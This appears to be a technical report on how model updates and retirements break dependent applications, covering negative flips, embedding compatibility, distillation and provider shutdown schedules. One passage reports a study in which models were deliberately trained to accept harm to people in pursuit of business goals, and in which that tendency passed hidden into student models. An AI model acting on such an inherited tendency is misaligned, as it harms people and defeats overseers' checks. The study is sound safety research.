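Fine-tuning ties a company to a model more strongly than prompting does, because the changes make sense only on top of that model's weights. If fine-tuning raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the company's contribution at that position is the added 0.03. In a different base model, the weight at that position does another job or doesn't exist, so adding 0.03 there achieves nothing useful. Hopkins and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model to a blended soup, because nobody can separate the company's additions from what was already in the base model.

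A company that has fine-tuned a model has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing to move to a new one. This is feasible if it has kept its training examples. If those examples were the old model's own answers, the new model will learn to imitate them, including their faults.

Smaller add-ons have the same limitation. A "soft prompt" is a learned list of numbers used in place of written instructions, for example to adapt a model to one user's tastes. Zhao, Gao and colleagues explain in *Don't Start Over* that soft prompts become obsolete when the underlying model changes and normally need complete retraining. They propose an adapter that converts the old prompts for the new model, which may reduce the dependence on a particular model.

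Embeddings make an application depend on a particular model through the data it stores. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To make an archive searchable, a company computes an embedding for each document once and stores it. When someone types a query, the software computes the query's embedding and looks for the closest ones in the archive.

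Embedding search works only if the same model embedded both the query and the archive. Suppose two models produce embeddings of two numbers each. The old model represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "invoice" as (0, 1), while the new one does the reverse. Either model could run the search alone. But if the company uses the new model for queries and keeps the old archive, a search for "dog" produces (0, 1) and finds the invoices. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and two models rarely differ by anything as simple as a swap. The software will probably report an error if the old and new embeddings differ in length, but if they have the same length, it will return poor results without an error.

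The company therefore has to recompute the whole archive before it can switch, and it needs the original texts to do so. It also has to reset any cut-off it used for similarity between embeddings. In preparing their study, for example, Yang and colleagues discarded any proposed requirement whose similarity to an existing one was above 0.9, as measured by OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. Another model might score the same pair of sentences differently, in which case 0.9 would no longer separate duplicates from the rest in the same way.

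Stored data can also complicate a rollback. Claude Fable 5.2 can read the reasoning that Fable 5.1 saved earlier in a conversation, but Fable 5.1 can't read Fable 5.2's. If a developer switches back mid-conversation, the older model continues without that reasoning. Anthropic warns that the first reply after the switch may be slower and more expensive.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Developers leave much of what they want out of their prompts and rely on the model to fill the gaps. Yang and colleagues call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, so that several inconsistent behaviours would all satisfy it. For example, a prompt for a travel assistant might not mention visas. If the model warns travellers about visas anyway, the developer may never notice that the product depends on these warnings.

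To study such cases, the team chose three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. They compiled 20 plausible requirements for each, drawing on existing prompts, a model's suggestions and the mistakes of smaller models. Each prompt in the main experiments stated only ten of the 20. The team varied which ten, so they could compare how well a model met the same requirement when it was stated and when it was not. Short programs and a language model judged the answers. In a sample, the language model's judgements agreed with people's 95.6 per cent of the time.

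Models often met unstated requirements. In 41.1 per cent of cases, they met the requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. They did best on requirements about format and much worse on those that apply only in some situations, such as warning about the weather.

The team then compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3 70B, checking whether newer versions met each requirement less often than older ones under the same prompt. Most cases stayed the same or improved, but 22.9 per cent got worse. Compliance fell by more than 20 per cent for 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After a minor update between May and August 2024, GPT-4o became 48 per cent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim.

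Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how models improve. Newer versions tend to follow written instructions better, which protects the stated requirements. An unstated requirement depends on the model's default behaviour, which may change whenever the developer trains it further. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits a later change to Claude. *Model migration anti patterns*, an online checklist, quotes Anthropic's warning that Claude Opus 4.7 "will not infer requests you didn't make", unlike its predecessor. Many developers would welcome a more literal model, but prompts that relied on the old model's guesses will work less well.

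Writing every requirement into the prompt only partly solves the problem. The models met a requirement 98.7 per cent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o averaged 85.0 per cent when the prompt stated 19 at once. Newer models probably handle long lists better. Developers also can't write down a requirement they haven't thought of, and they will usually leave it out of their tests too.

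The study used 60 requirements and artificial prompts, so the 22.9 per cent does not estimate how many real products an update harms. A travel assistant whose answers become harder to skim may still satisfy its users.

### How the number of dependents affects the risk

A model update that is very unlikely to break any particular dependent will probably still break at least one if there are thousands of them. If an update breaks each of N dependents with probability p, and the failures are independent, the probability that it breaks none of them is (1 − p)^N.

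If a change to the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking each dependent, independently of the others, the chance of breaking none is about 90 per cent with 100 dependents and about 0.7 per cent with 5,000. The expected number of breakages among 5,000 dependents is 5,000 × 0.001 = 5. To have an even chance of breaking none of them, the provider would have to reduce the chance of breaking each one to about 1 in 7,200.

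The value of 0.001 is only an illustration and may be too low for applications that rely on many unstated behaviours. If an application has ten unstated requirements, each with a 5.9 per cent chance of a large fall, the same formula gives a 46 per cent chance of at least one large fall. Not every such fall would break the application, but p could easily be well above 0.001.

Independence is the weaker assumption. Dependents often share a software library, a popular prompt template or a reliance on the same habit of the model, so one change can break many at once. Anthropic's guide lists several changes of this kind. For example, on most platforms Fable 5.2 rejects every request that uses an earlier version of the tool for operating a computer. Correlation leaves the expected number of breakages at five but changes how they are distributed:

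| How 5,000 dependents fail (p = 0.001) | Chance that none break | Fewest that break if any do |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.7% | 1 |
| In 50 groups of 100, each failing as a whole | 95.1% | 100 |
| All together | 99.9% | 5,000 |

When failures are correlated, most updates cause no trouble and a few cause a great deal. Correlated failures are also easier to find in advance. Suppose the provider first tries an update on 100 randomly chosen dependents. If the update would break one group of 100, the trial has about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them, compared with a less than 10 per cent chance of revealing any failure when failures are independent.

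The provider can therefore expect to find many of the large, shared failures before release and warn customers about them, as Anthropic does in its guide. It will find most of the scattered ones only after release. Five broken applications out of 5,000 would not normally stop a provider from updating a model, but the provider cannot reliably tell beforehand whether one of the five is a hospital's triage system.

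## What breaks when a new model version replaces an old one

A new model version can be better on average and still fail at tasks that the old version handled well. A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version gets wrong.

Suppose a company tests two versions on the same 1,000 items. The old model gets 800 right. The new one fixes 80 of the old one's mistakes but breaks 50 of its right answers:

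| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 750 | 50 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 120 |

The score rises from 80 to 83 per cent, yet the negative flip rate is 50 ÷ 800 = 6.25 per cent. Nobody could work out this rate from the two scores, because the change in score depends only on the number of fixes minus the number of breakages. The score would also have risen to 83 per cent if the new model had fixed 30 items and broken none, a negative flip rate of zero, or if it had fixed all 200 and broken 170, a rate of 21.25 per cent.

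A rollback also causes negative flips. If the company rolled back to the old model, it would lose the 80 fixes, or 9.6 per cent of what the new model got right.

Some researchers divide the breakages by the total number of items, which would give 5 per cent in this example, so rates from different studies are not always comparable.

### Three versions of GPT

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) contains the most careful measurements of commercial models. In July and August 2026, Xu and Wu tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test items: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 tasks with precise instructions that a program can check. They kept the prompts and settings the same for all three models, as a company does when it changes only the model's name in its code.

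A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a right answer from one version and a wrong answer from the next may be due to chance. Xu and Wu therefore asked every model each question 50 times, collecting 135,000 answers. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the change met two conditions.

The first condition was statistical significance, judged by Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were equally good. If the old model is right 45 times out of 50 and the new one 30 times, that probability is about 1 in 1,000. When hundreds of items are tested, some will pass by luck, so Xu and Wu used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5 per cent. The second condition was that the share of right answers had to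 change by at least 20 percentage points.

To check the procedure, they pooled the 100 answers that two versions gave to each item and dealt them out again at random, 1,000 times. The reshuffled "versions" did not really differ, so any change would have been a false alarm. In at least 95 per cent of the reshuffles, the procedure flagged nothing at all. With the real data, it flagged many items in both directions:

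| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
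| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The average rose in six of the nine comparisons, but in those six between 4.4 and 8.3 per cent of all items became reliably worse. An item that falls from 90 to 60 per cent correct counts as worse even though the new model still usually gets it right, so these figures are not negative flip rates.

For the instruction tasks, the size of the loss depends on how strictly the answers are marked. The official checker has a strict mode and a loose mode that ignores some formatting differences. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the average score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking and by 0.04 points under loose marking. Sol followed instructions less exactly, but its answers were otherwise about as good, so the decline matters mainly to applications that parse them.

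The cost of running an application can also change. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. The average instruction task took 1,357 tokens with GPT-5.5 and 1,847 with Sol, an increase of 36 per cent. The earlier upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 had roughly halved the average for mathematics tasks.

A company that tests each item only once will miss many of these changes. Xu and Wu picked one answer per item at random from each model and compared the results with the full data. The single answers went from right to wrong in only 87 of the 202 reliable declines. They also did so in 88 other cases, most of which were either too uncertain to classify or showed no meaningful change.

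The percentages probably overstate what happens in routine work. Xu and Wu looked for tests on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and rejected several well-known ones, such as MMLU-Pro, because too few items met that condition. A new model is less likely to do worse at an easier task, such as sorting emails into obvious categories. Developers could also rewrite the prompt for the new model, which Xu and Wu did not allow. But these tests check only whether an answer is right or a stated instruction was followed, so they would miss changes in the unstated behaviour that many applications rely on. The study shows that a model with a higher average score can still do worse on some cases, but not how many real products an upgrade would break.

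### Predicting which cases will get worse

If a company could tell in advance which requests a new model would get wrong, it could send them to a person or back to the old model. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs of these errors in five updates to open-weight models, using tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

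The updates caused many negative flips. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, the score on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions rose by 2.1 points, but the new model got wrong 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly, a negative flip rate of 29.3 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rate for the same update was only 2.6 per cent. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the difference. The models had to choose an MMLU-Pro answer without working through the question, and Qwen2.5 was right less than half the time. Some of its right answers must have been guesses, which a new model would not necessarily repeat.

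Sheng and Lu tested two kinds of warning sign. The first was the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer. The second was how much the two versions differed on the same request, for example in the probability they gave to the same text. Sheng and Lu scored each sign by the chance that it would rank a random negative flip as riskier than a random case without one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

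On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85, but only on questions the old model had answered correctly. A company handling live requests doesn't know which questions those are, and without that information the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Differences between the versions were more often useful for programming and harder mathematics, though not for every update. Combining several signs rarely helped.

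The researchers also simulated sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. In one update to Google's Gemma, this repaired 29 per cent of the negative flips on a programming test and raised the overall score by 1.8 points. In an update to Llama, it repaired 31 per cent but didn't raise the overall score, because the old model failed an equal number of requests that the new model had got right. The researchers chose which warning signs to use after seeing the results, so a company choosing in advance might do worse.

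All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the newest dates from April 2025. The failure to find a universal sign therefore doesn't rule one out for larger models. But most of the signs require access to a model's internal calculations, which a commercial API usually doesn't provide in full. Sending requests back to the old model also requires someone to keep it running, so a company that relied on this safeguard would have a new reason to oppose the model's retirement.

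### Updates to graders and search tools

Companies also use models to grade other software, for instance by rating how relevant each search result is to a query. If an update changes the grader, the company's measurements change even though the search engine hasn't. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares ratings from successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 3. It uses two existing grading prompts, one that asks for a rating directly and one that has the model check the text against a list of questions first.

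With the direct prompt, the regression rate was 22.6 per cent when Qwen 3.0 replaced Qwen 2.5 and 28.0 per cent when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini. Yu and colleagues describe the GPT figure as a share of the old model's correct ratings, but their other results show that it must be a share of all ratings. GPT-4o mini was right about 58 per cent of the time, so losing 28 per cent of its correct ratings would have lowered accuracy by only 16 points, but accuracy fell by about 21. As a share of the old model's correct ratings, the rates are about 38 per cent for Qwen and 48 per cent for GPT.

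The same GPT update improved accuracy with the question-list prompt. Small updates caused far fewer regressions. With the direct prompt, 2.3 per cent of all ratings regressed between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. A company therefore can't judge an update by its effect on someone else's prompt, or predict the effect of a large update from that of a small one.

To find out why ratings got worse, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the written reasoning of older and newer Gemini versions. It attributed 18 per cent of the regressions with the question-list prompt to cases where the newer version reasoned soundly but gave a rating that contradicted its reasoning. This share is tentative because the researchers checked only 50 of the nearly 12,000 explanations by hand.

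This experiment is closer to real use than an exam, because people already use such prompts to evaluate search engines. But it counts a rating of 2 instead of 3 as a complete failure, even though human raters also disagree about such cases. A company that only wants to know which of two search engines is better might reach the same conclusion with either grader.

An update to one component may also harm the final product less than it harms the component itself. Many applications use a retriever, a program that searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to a language model. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, which matches words, with three newer retrievers that use neural networks. They counted a negative flip when BM25 had found a relevant passage and its replacement did not.

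Every replacement found relevant passages for more questions overall than the version it replaced. When the retriever returned only one passage, the negative flip rate was between 8.6 and 37.5 per cent, depending on the retriever and the collection. With ten passages, the rate was between 1.9 and 12.4 per cent, because a relevant passage that dropped from first place to fourth still reached the model.

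Irankhah and Arif then had a small language model answer questions from one collection using the ten passages. The model's answer went from right to wrong in only 15 to 21 per cent of the retrieval flips. In most of the others, the model had already been wrong with BM25's passages. A stronger model might have answered more questions correctly from those passages, and so could have lost more correct answers. The researchers also caution that the lists of relevant passages may be incomplete, in which case some flips are not real losses.

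Combining the old and new rankings reduced the damage. On one collection, a mixed list of ten passages cut broken questions from 97 to 23 but also reduced the net gain from 1,177 questions to 873. On another collection, mixing improved both figures. This solution keeps the old component in service, as does sending requests back to an old model.

### Training a new model to be compatible

Developers can also try to prevent breakages while they train the new model. Early work aimed to let companies change their embedding model without recomputing their stored embeddings. In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained a new model whose embeddings are compatible with those already stored.

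Their experiments used face recognition. During training, an embedding model works together with a classifier, which uses the embedding to name the person in the photograph. Shen and colleagues kept the old model's classifier and gave the new model two tasks. Its embeddings had to let a new classifier name each person, and they also had to let the old classifier do so. The training process minimises

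total error = error with the new classifier + λ × error with the old classifier,

where λ sets the importance of compatibility. The old classifier cannot change, so the new model has to put each person's embedding in a place where the old classifier will recognise it.

The researchers then searched for faces with different combinations of models. The ranges cover three variants of their method:

| Model for the search photograph | Model for the stored archive | People correctly identified |
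|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, ordinary training | Old | 0.0% |
| New, compatible training | Old | 67.2–70.7% |
| New, compatible training | Same new model | 73.6–74.4% |
| New, ordinary training | Same new model | 76.9% |

Compatible training gave the company part of the improvement without recomputing anything. But even after it recomputed the archive, the compatible model would still be 2.5 to 3.3 points worse than one trained without the restriction. Later work confirms that this problem is common. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) notes that new embeddings distinguish items less well when they have to fit imperfect old ones, and *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) reports that compatible models often perform worse than independently trained ones. *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing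 Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025) loosens the restriction to try to recover some of the loss.

Compatibility with an old model's archive can also last for several generations. Shen and colleagues trained a second model to be compatible with a first, and a third to be compatible with the second. The third model searched the first model's archive better than the first model did, although they had not trained it to match the first.

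A common way to reduce negative flips in language models is distillation, in which the new model (the "student") learns to reproduce the outputs of the old one (the "teacher"). Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, applied this to adapters, small sets of extra weights that fit a general model to one task. At each word or part of a word, they trained the new model's adapter to match the new model if the adapter's current prediction was right, and the old model if it was wrong.

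In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this method reduced negative flips from 10.3 to 6.1 per cent of all items on a test that asks for the best continuation of a text. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9 to 79.5 per cent. The method worked best when the two models were about equally good. When the old model was far worse, as on one mathematics test where it got only 3.4 per cent right, matching it made the new model less accurate.

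Other methods set a limit on negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a way to teach a model to decline questions it can't answer while limiting how many previously correct answers it may lose. This is similar to a safety correction, where the developer wants the model to stop doing something without damaging the rest of its behaviour. However, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that protecting the categories an image classifier already knows may make it worse at learning new ones.

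### How a successor can inherit faults

Compatibility is harmless if it preserves only correct answers. But Echterhoff and colleagues argue that when a new model can't answer correctly, it should preferably repeat the old model's mistake, because users may have learned to cope with it. The nurses in the triage example have done this by treating a 3 for chest pain as nearly a 2. If the new model gave such patients a 4, the nurses' habit would no longer protect them.

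The same policy would also preserve unnoticed mistakes, such as the triage model's low ratings for infections in elderly patients. Training can therefore keep behaviour from changing, just as the hospitals' acceptance test did. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method might pass on the old model's biases, but they did not test whether it does.

One precaution is to train the new model to copy the old one only where the old one was right. When Echterhoff and colleagues tried this on a test of everyday physical reasoning, it reduced negative flips (answers the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) by 20 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for their preferred rule, and it raised accuracy by less. This method also requires someone to know the right answers. Hospitals can compare a triage score with what later happened to the patient, but they may have no such record for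 an assistant's tone or its willingness to mention doubts.

A model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's other tendencies, even when all the answers are correct. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of harm to people when this helped it reach a business goal, and another to avoid such risks. They then trained smaller student models on only the correct answers these two models gave to ordinary science and reasoning questions, none of which involved a harmful request.

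The student models got better at the questions, but they also picked up their teacher's tendency to avoid or accept harm. When a business goal conflicted with human safety, a student based on IBM's Granite model avoided the harmful option 52 per cent of the time if it had learned from the cautious teacher, and 28 per cent if it had learned from the other. Part of this effect came from the roughly 2 per cent of positions in the training text where the two teachers would have chosen different next words or symbols. Many of these were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather", so a person checking the data would have had little chance of spotting the problem. When Tang and Yen left those positions out of the training, the gap fell from 23 points to under 10. Further training towards safer choices made the students more cautious but did not remove the difference between them.

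The teachers in this experiment had unusually strong tendencies because the researchers had instilled them. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and it did not consistently change how often students complied with openly harmful requests. Still, developers who train a successor on its predecessor's answers may not be able to keep out a misaligned tendency just by checking that each answer is correct.

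Distillation may even copy mistakes more readily than knowledge. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 small models and compared students with similar models trained without the teacher. In many cases the students were hardly more like the teacher than the other models were. Where distillation made a clear difference, it mostly increased agreement on the teacher's wrong answers, probably because a model can learn the right answers from the training data but can learn the teacher's particular mistakes only from the teacher. The experiments used images, sounds and very small language models, so the effect may differ in large commercial language models.

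Copying can also fail to preserve corrections made to the old model. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) points out that a student can match its teacher's general performance without acquiring all of its behaviour, and that distillation can change social biases in ways that ordinary test scores don't show. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), teachers that had been partly debiased did not reliably pass on the improvement, and a student could end up more biased than its teacher. If the triage provider had corrected the old model's treatment of elderly patients, the hospitals would need to check that the correction survived in the successor, even if the two models' scores agreed on almost every other case.

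## How companies retire models and how applications respond

A customer who fears regressions can keep using an old snapshot until the provider retires it. The main providers publish retirement dates in advance, so anyone can check whether retirements go ahead when many applications are not ready.

### Stages and notice periods

Anthropic puts each Claude model in one of four stages: active, legacy (no longer updated), deprecated or retired. OpenAI has three: active, deprecated and shutdown.

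Microsoft sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers through Azure, its cloud computing service. It divides a model's availability on Azure into five stages and gives "deprecated" a different meaning. Existing customers can still build new applications on a deprecated model, but new customers cannot use it.

The providers also differ in how much warning they promise:

| Provider | Generally available models | Preview models |
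|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | Sometimes only 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | No separate figure |
| Google | Earliest possible date at release, exact date later | At least 2 weeks |
| Microsoft Azure | Date set at launch, reminder at least 60 days before | At least 30 days |

Google's retirement dates are the least firm. Google also keeps separate schedules for its two developer services, so the same model may disappear from one before the other, according to *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* in Tom's Guide.

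Azure's retirement dates are the firmest. Microsoft normally sets a model's retirement for 18 months after launch and tells customers that the dates "aren't extendable". It closes the model to new customers after 12 months, which limits new dependence on it in the last six. But Microsoft chooses the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a better model may appear in the meantime. Customers therefore know the deadline long before they know which model Microsoft will choose as the replacement. Like OpenAI, Microsoft can also retire a model sooner if it finds a security or compliance problem.

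### Why providers withdraw old models

Anthropic's stated reason, the need for capacity, follows from how providers run models. To answer requests, a model's weights have to be in the memory of specialised chips. A large model fills several chips, which stay occupied however few customers use it. The chips also work most efficiently when they process many requests together, so each answer from an unpopular model costs more to produce. Azure's launch plans reflect the same constraint. Microsoft brings new models to single-region deployments last, as it retires older models and reassigns their capacity.

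OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives other reasons for retiring models. It says that one group had "declining usage", and that the company withdrew a later group to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. These reasons are compatible with Anthropic's, since a little-used model wastes the most capacity.

All these reasons eventually apply to every model, including one with no known fault. Routine retirement therefore limits how long even an undiscovered fault can remain in a particular set of hosted weights, although a successor can still inherit it.

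### How long models last

Most of Anthropic's older model names contain a date, usually a few days or weeks before release. Counting from that date gives these approximate lifespans:

| Claude model | Date in name | Retired | Notice | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 21 Jul 2025 | 181 days | 17 months |
| Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 189 days | 22 months |
| Haiku 3 | 7 Mar 2024 | 20 Apr 2026 | 60 days | 25 months |
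| Sonnet 3.5 (first version) | 20 Jun 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 76 days | 16 months |
| Sonnet 3.5 (second version) | 22 Oct 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 76 days | 12 months |
| Haiku 3.5 | 22 Oct 2024 | 19 Feb 2026 | 62 days | 16 months |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 19 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 114 days | 12 months |
| Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 62 days | 13 months |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 61 days | 12 months |
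| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 days | 14 months |

The median lifetime is 14 months. The three Claude 3 models lasted between 17 and 25 months, and later models lasted at most about 16. Anthropic's notice periods also shortened, from about six months in early 2025 to about two in 2026. If dependence on Claude models were making them harder to retire, both lifetimes and notice periods should have grown.

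OpenAI's models have generally lasted longer, but their lifespans are getting shorter too. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 ran for 40 months, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, is due to shut down after 16 months, on 11 December 2026. On Azure, Microsoft lists several recent models with a planned life of one year. GPT-5.5, for example, has a version date of 24 April 2026 and a retirement date of 23 April 2027.

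Kim cites trackers that put current model lifespans at 6 to 12 months. That estimate is too low for the main Claude and GPT models, but it fits some specialised ones. OpenAI removed its programming model GPT-5.2-Codex from its API in July 2026, about six months after the model's version date on Azure.

Embedding models are an exception. OpenAI released text-embedding-ada-002 in December 2022, and Azure plans to keep it until 15 April 2027, more than four years later. It was also absent from OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns in November 2026. Microsoft says embedding models have "extended timelines" but doesn't explain why. This is probably because customers would have to recompute their stored archives if a model were retired. If so, embedding models are the clearest example of hosted weights that are kept longer because customers' data depends on them.

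Providers can retire embedding models. In July 2023, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down 16 first-generation ones on 4 January 2024.

### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

On 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced what Kim calls the largest deprecation to date. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the first snapshot of GPT-4o and several reasoning models, along with many customers' fine-tuned versions, would stop working on 23 October.

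Developers objected in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One urged OpenAI to keep the fine-tuned models because customers had spent so much time adapting them. Another threatened to move to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models instead of fine-tuning with OpenAI again.

OpenAI went ahead and took the models out of service on 23 October, according to *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine BIT. By mid-November they had also disappeared from OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns.

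Providers have postponed other retirements:

| Model | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 snapshot | June 2024 at the earliest | 26 March 2026 |
| codex-mini-latest | 16 January 2026 | 12 February 2026 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31 March 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| GPT-4o mini text-to-speech, March 2025 snapshot | 23 July 2026 | 6 January 2027 |

The first of these was only an earliest possible date, and the original date for codex-mini-latest comes from a list that a forum participant compiled.

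Developers had complained that the text-to-speech model's replacement did not follow instructions properly. In August, OpenAI's deprecations page listed the older model as already shut down, but by November it listed the model as deprecated, with a shutdown date in January. OpenAI has not explained the change, which may be unrelated to the complaints. If the complaints did prompt it, they delayed the shutdown by less than six months.

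OpenAI has also given less notice than its own policy requires. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots would leave the API on 14 January 2027. This gave developers three months, although OpenAI promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no reason. The missing notice drew complaints in a thread on OpenAI's forum, but OpenAI had not changed the date by mid-November.

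The recommended replacement for all these models is GPT-6 Luna. According to Digital Matters, it costs less per token than any of them, but it reasons by default, which can raise the total bill, slow responses and break older code. Customers with fine-tuned versions have a harder problem, because OpenAI no longer offers a base model to repeat the fine-tuning on.

### How one model can have several retirement dates

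A shutdown in one service does not necessarily end a model's use elsewhere. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, for example, but left it in the API. GPT-4.1 has at least five end dates:

| Service | Last date for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant | 1 June 2026 |
| Azure | 14 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's API | 14 January 2027 |
| Azure, customers' fine-tuned versions | 14 October 2027 |
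| Azure Government, for US public bodies | 14 October 2027 |

Copilot's users had the least warning, because GitHub published *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) only 25 days before removing the model. Microsoft, by contrast, plans to serve GPT-4.1 to government customers for a year longer than to ordinary ones. Government bodies and customers with fine-tuned models probably find it hardest to switch models, so these extensions suggest that customers who depend on a model can keep it in service for longer. However, Microsoft set an end date for the extensions in advance.

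Services also differ in how they handle requests to a retired model. By default, the request fails, which makes the problem obvious but stops the application. A service can instead send the request to a newer model, as Microsoft does for many Azure customers. In March 2026, it moved some GPT-4o applications to GPT-5.1 this way. Customers can choose to upgrade when a new default version appears, to wait until retirement, or never to upgrade automatically. In the triage example, the hospitals would have to refuse automatic upgrades because their approval covers only one snapshot. If they had not finished their checks by the retirement date, the assistant would stop working.

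Make, a service for connecting programs without writing code, has handled model retirements in two ways. In *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, Make told customers that GPT-4.1 would process requests to several retired versions of GPT-4, though menus might still display the old model's name. When OpenAI retired two chat models in August, Make warned that workflows using them would stop. Automatic replacement keeps an application running, but it can introduce the regressions that Xu and Wu measured, and the customer may not know that the model has changed.

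### How Kim studied migrations

Kim provides the best evidence of whether applications are ready when a model is retired. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for commits (recorded changes to code) whose messages combined the name of a retired model or service with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026.

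Kim then compared the messages with a table of 46 retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A commit counted only if its message contained the retired model's name and a verb such as "replace" or "remove". Kim also discarded commits that moved an application to the retired model. For example, when Google retired Gemini 1.5, many projects moved to Gemini 2.0, which Google later retired as well. This left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

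Automatic matching makes mistakes, so two researchers independently read a sample of 300 commits. They agreed closely on most questions and judged 62 per cent of the commits to be real migrations. Many of the others only updated documentation or a list of models.

False matches were more common among commits made before a shutdown, so Kim corrected the totals. In the raw data, 72 per cent of commits came after the shutdown date. If 40 per cent of the early commits and 70 per cent of the late ones were real migrations, every 100 commits would include about 11 early migrations and 50 late ones, so 82 per cent of real migrations would be late. Kim's correction used separate rates for each provider and also came to 82 per cent, with a margin of a few points.

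### How late the migrations were

The median migration came 39 days after the model was shut down. Of the migrations made after shutdown, only 9 per cent came within a week and 55 per cent within three months. Popular projects were no better prepared than obscure ones.

The sample supports a weaker claim than Kim's conclusion that most applications migrated only after they had stopped working. The two researchers classed only 40 per cent of the late migrations as repairs to a working product. Another 45 per cent looked like planned changes, with no mention of a failure, and 14 per cent were tidying up. If 82 per cent of migrations were late, about a third of all migrations clearly followed a breakdown. The true share may be higher, since programmers don't always mention what went wrong. Many of these applications may also not have been in active use, or may have stopped using the model earlier.

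In about 8 per cent of the real migrations, the failure was hard to notice because the application had hidden the error, for example by showing users an apology or returning an empty result. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. In other cases, developers changed the model's name but the application still failed, because the new model rejected a setting that the old one had accepted.

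### The effect of longer notice

Developers migrated late from Anthropic's models in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 66 per cent for OpenAI's and 64 per cent for Google's. Anthropic gave the shortest notice of the three companies. In the week after it shut down three of its models, developers made 25 times as many migrations as in a normal week before the shutdown.

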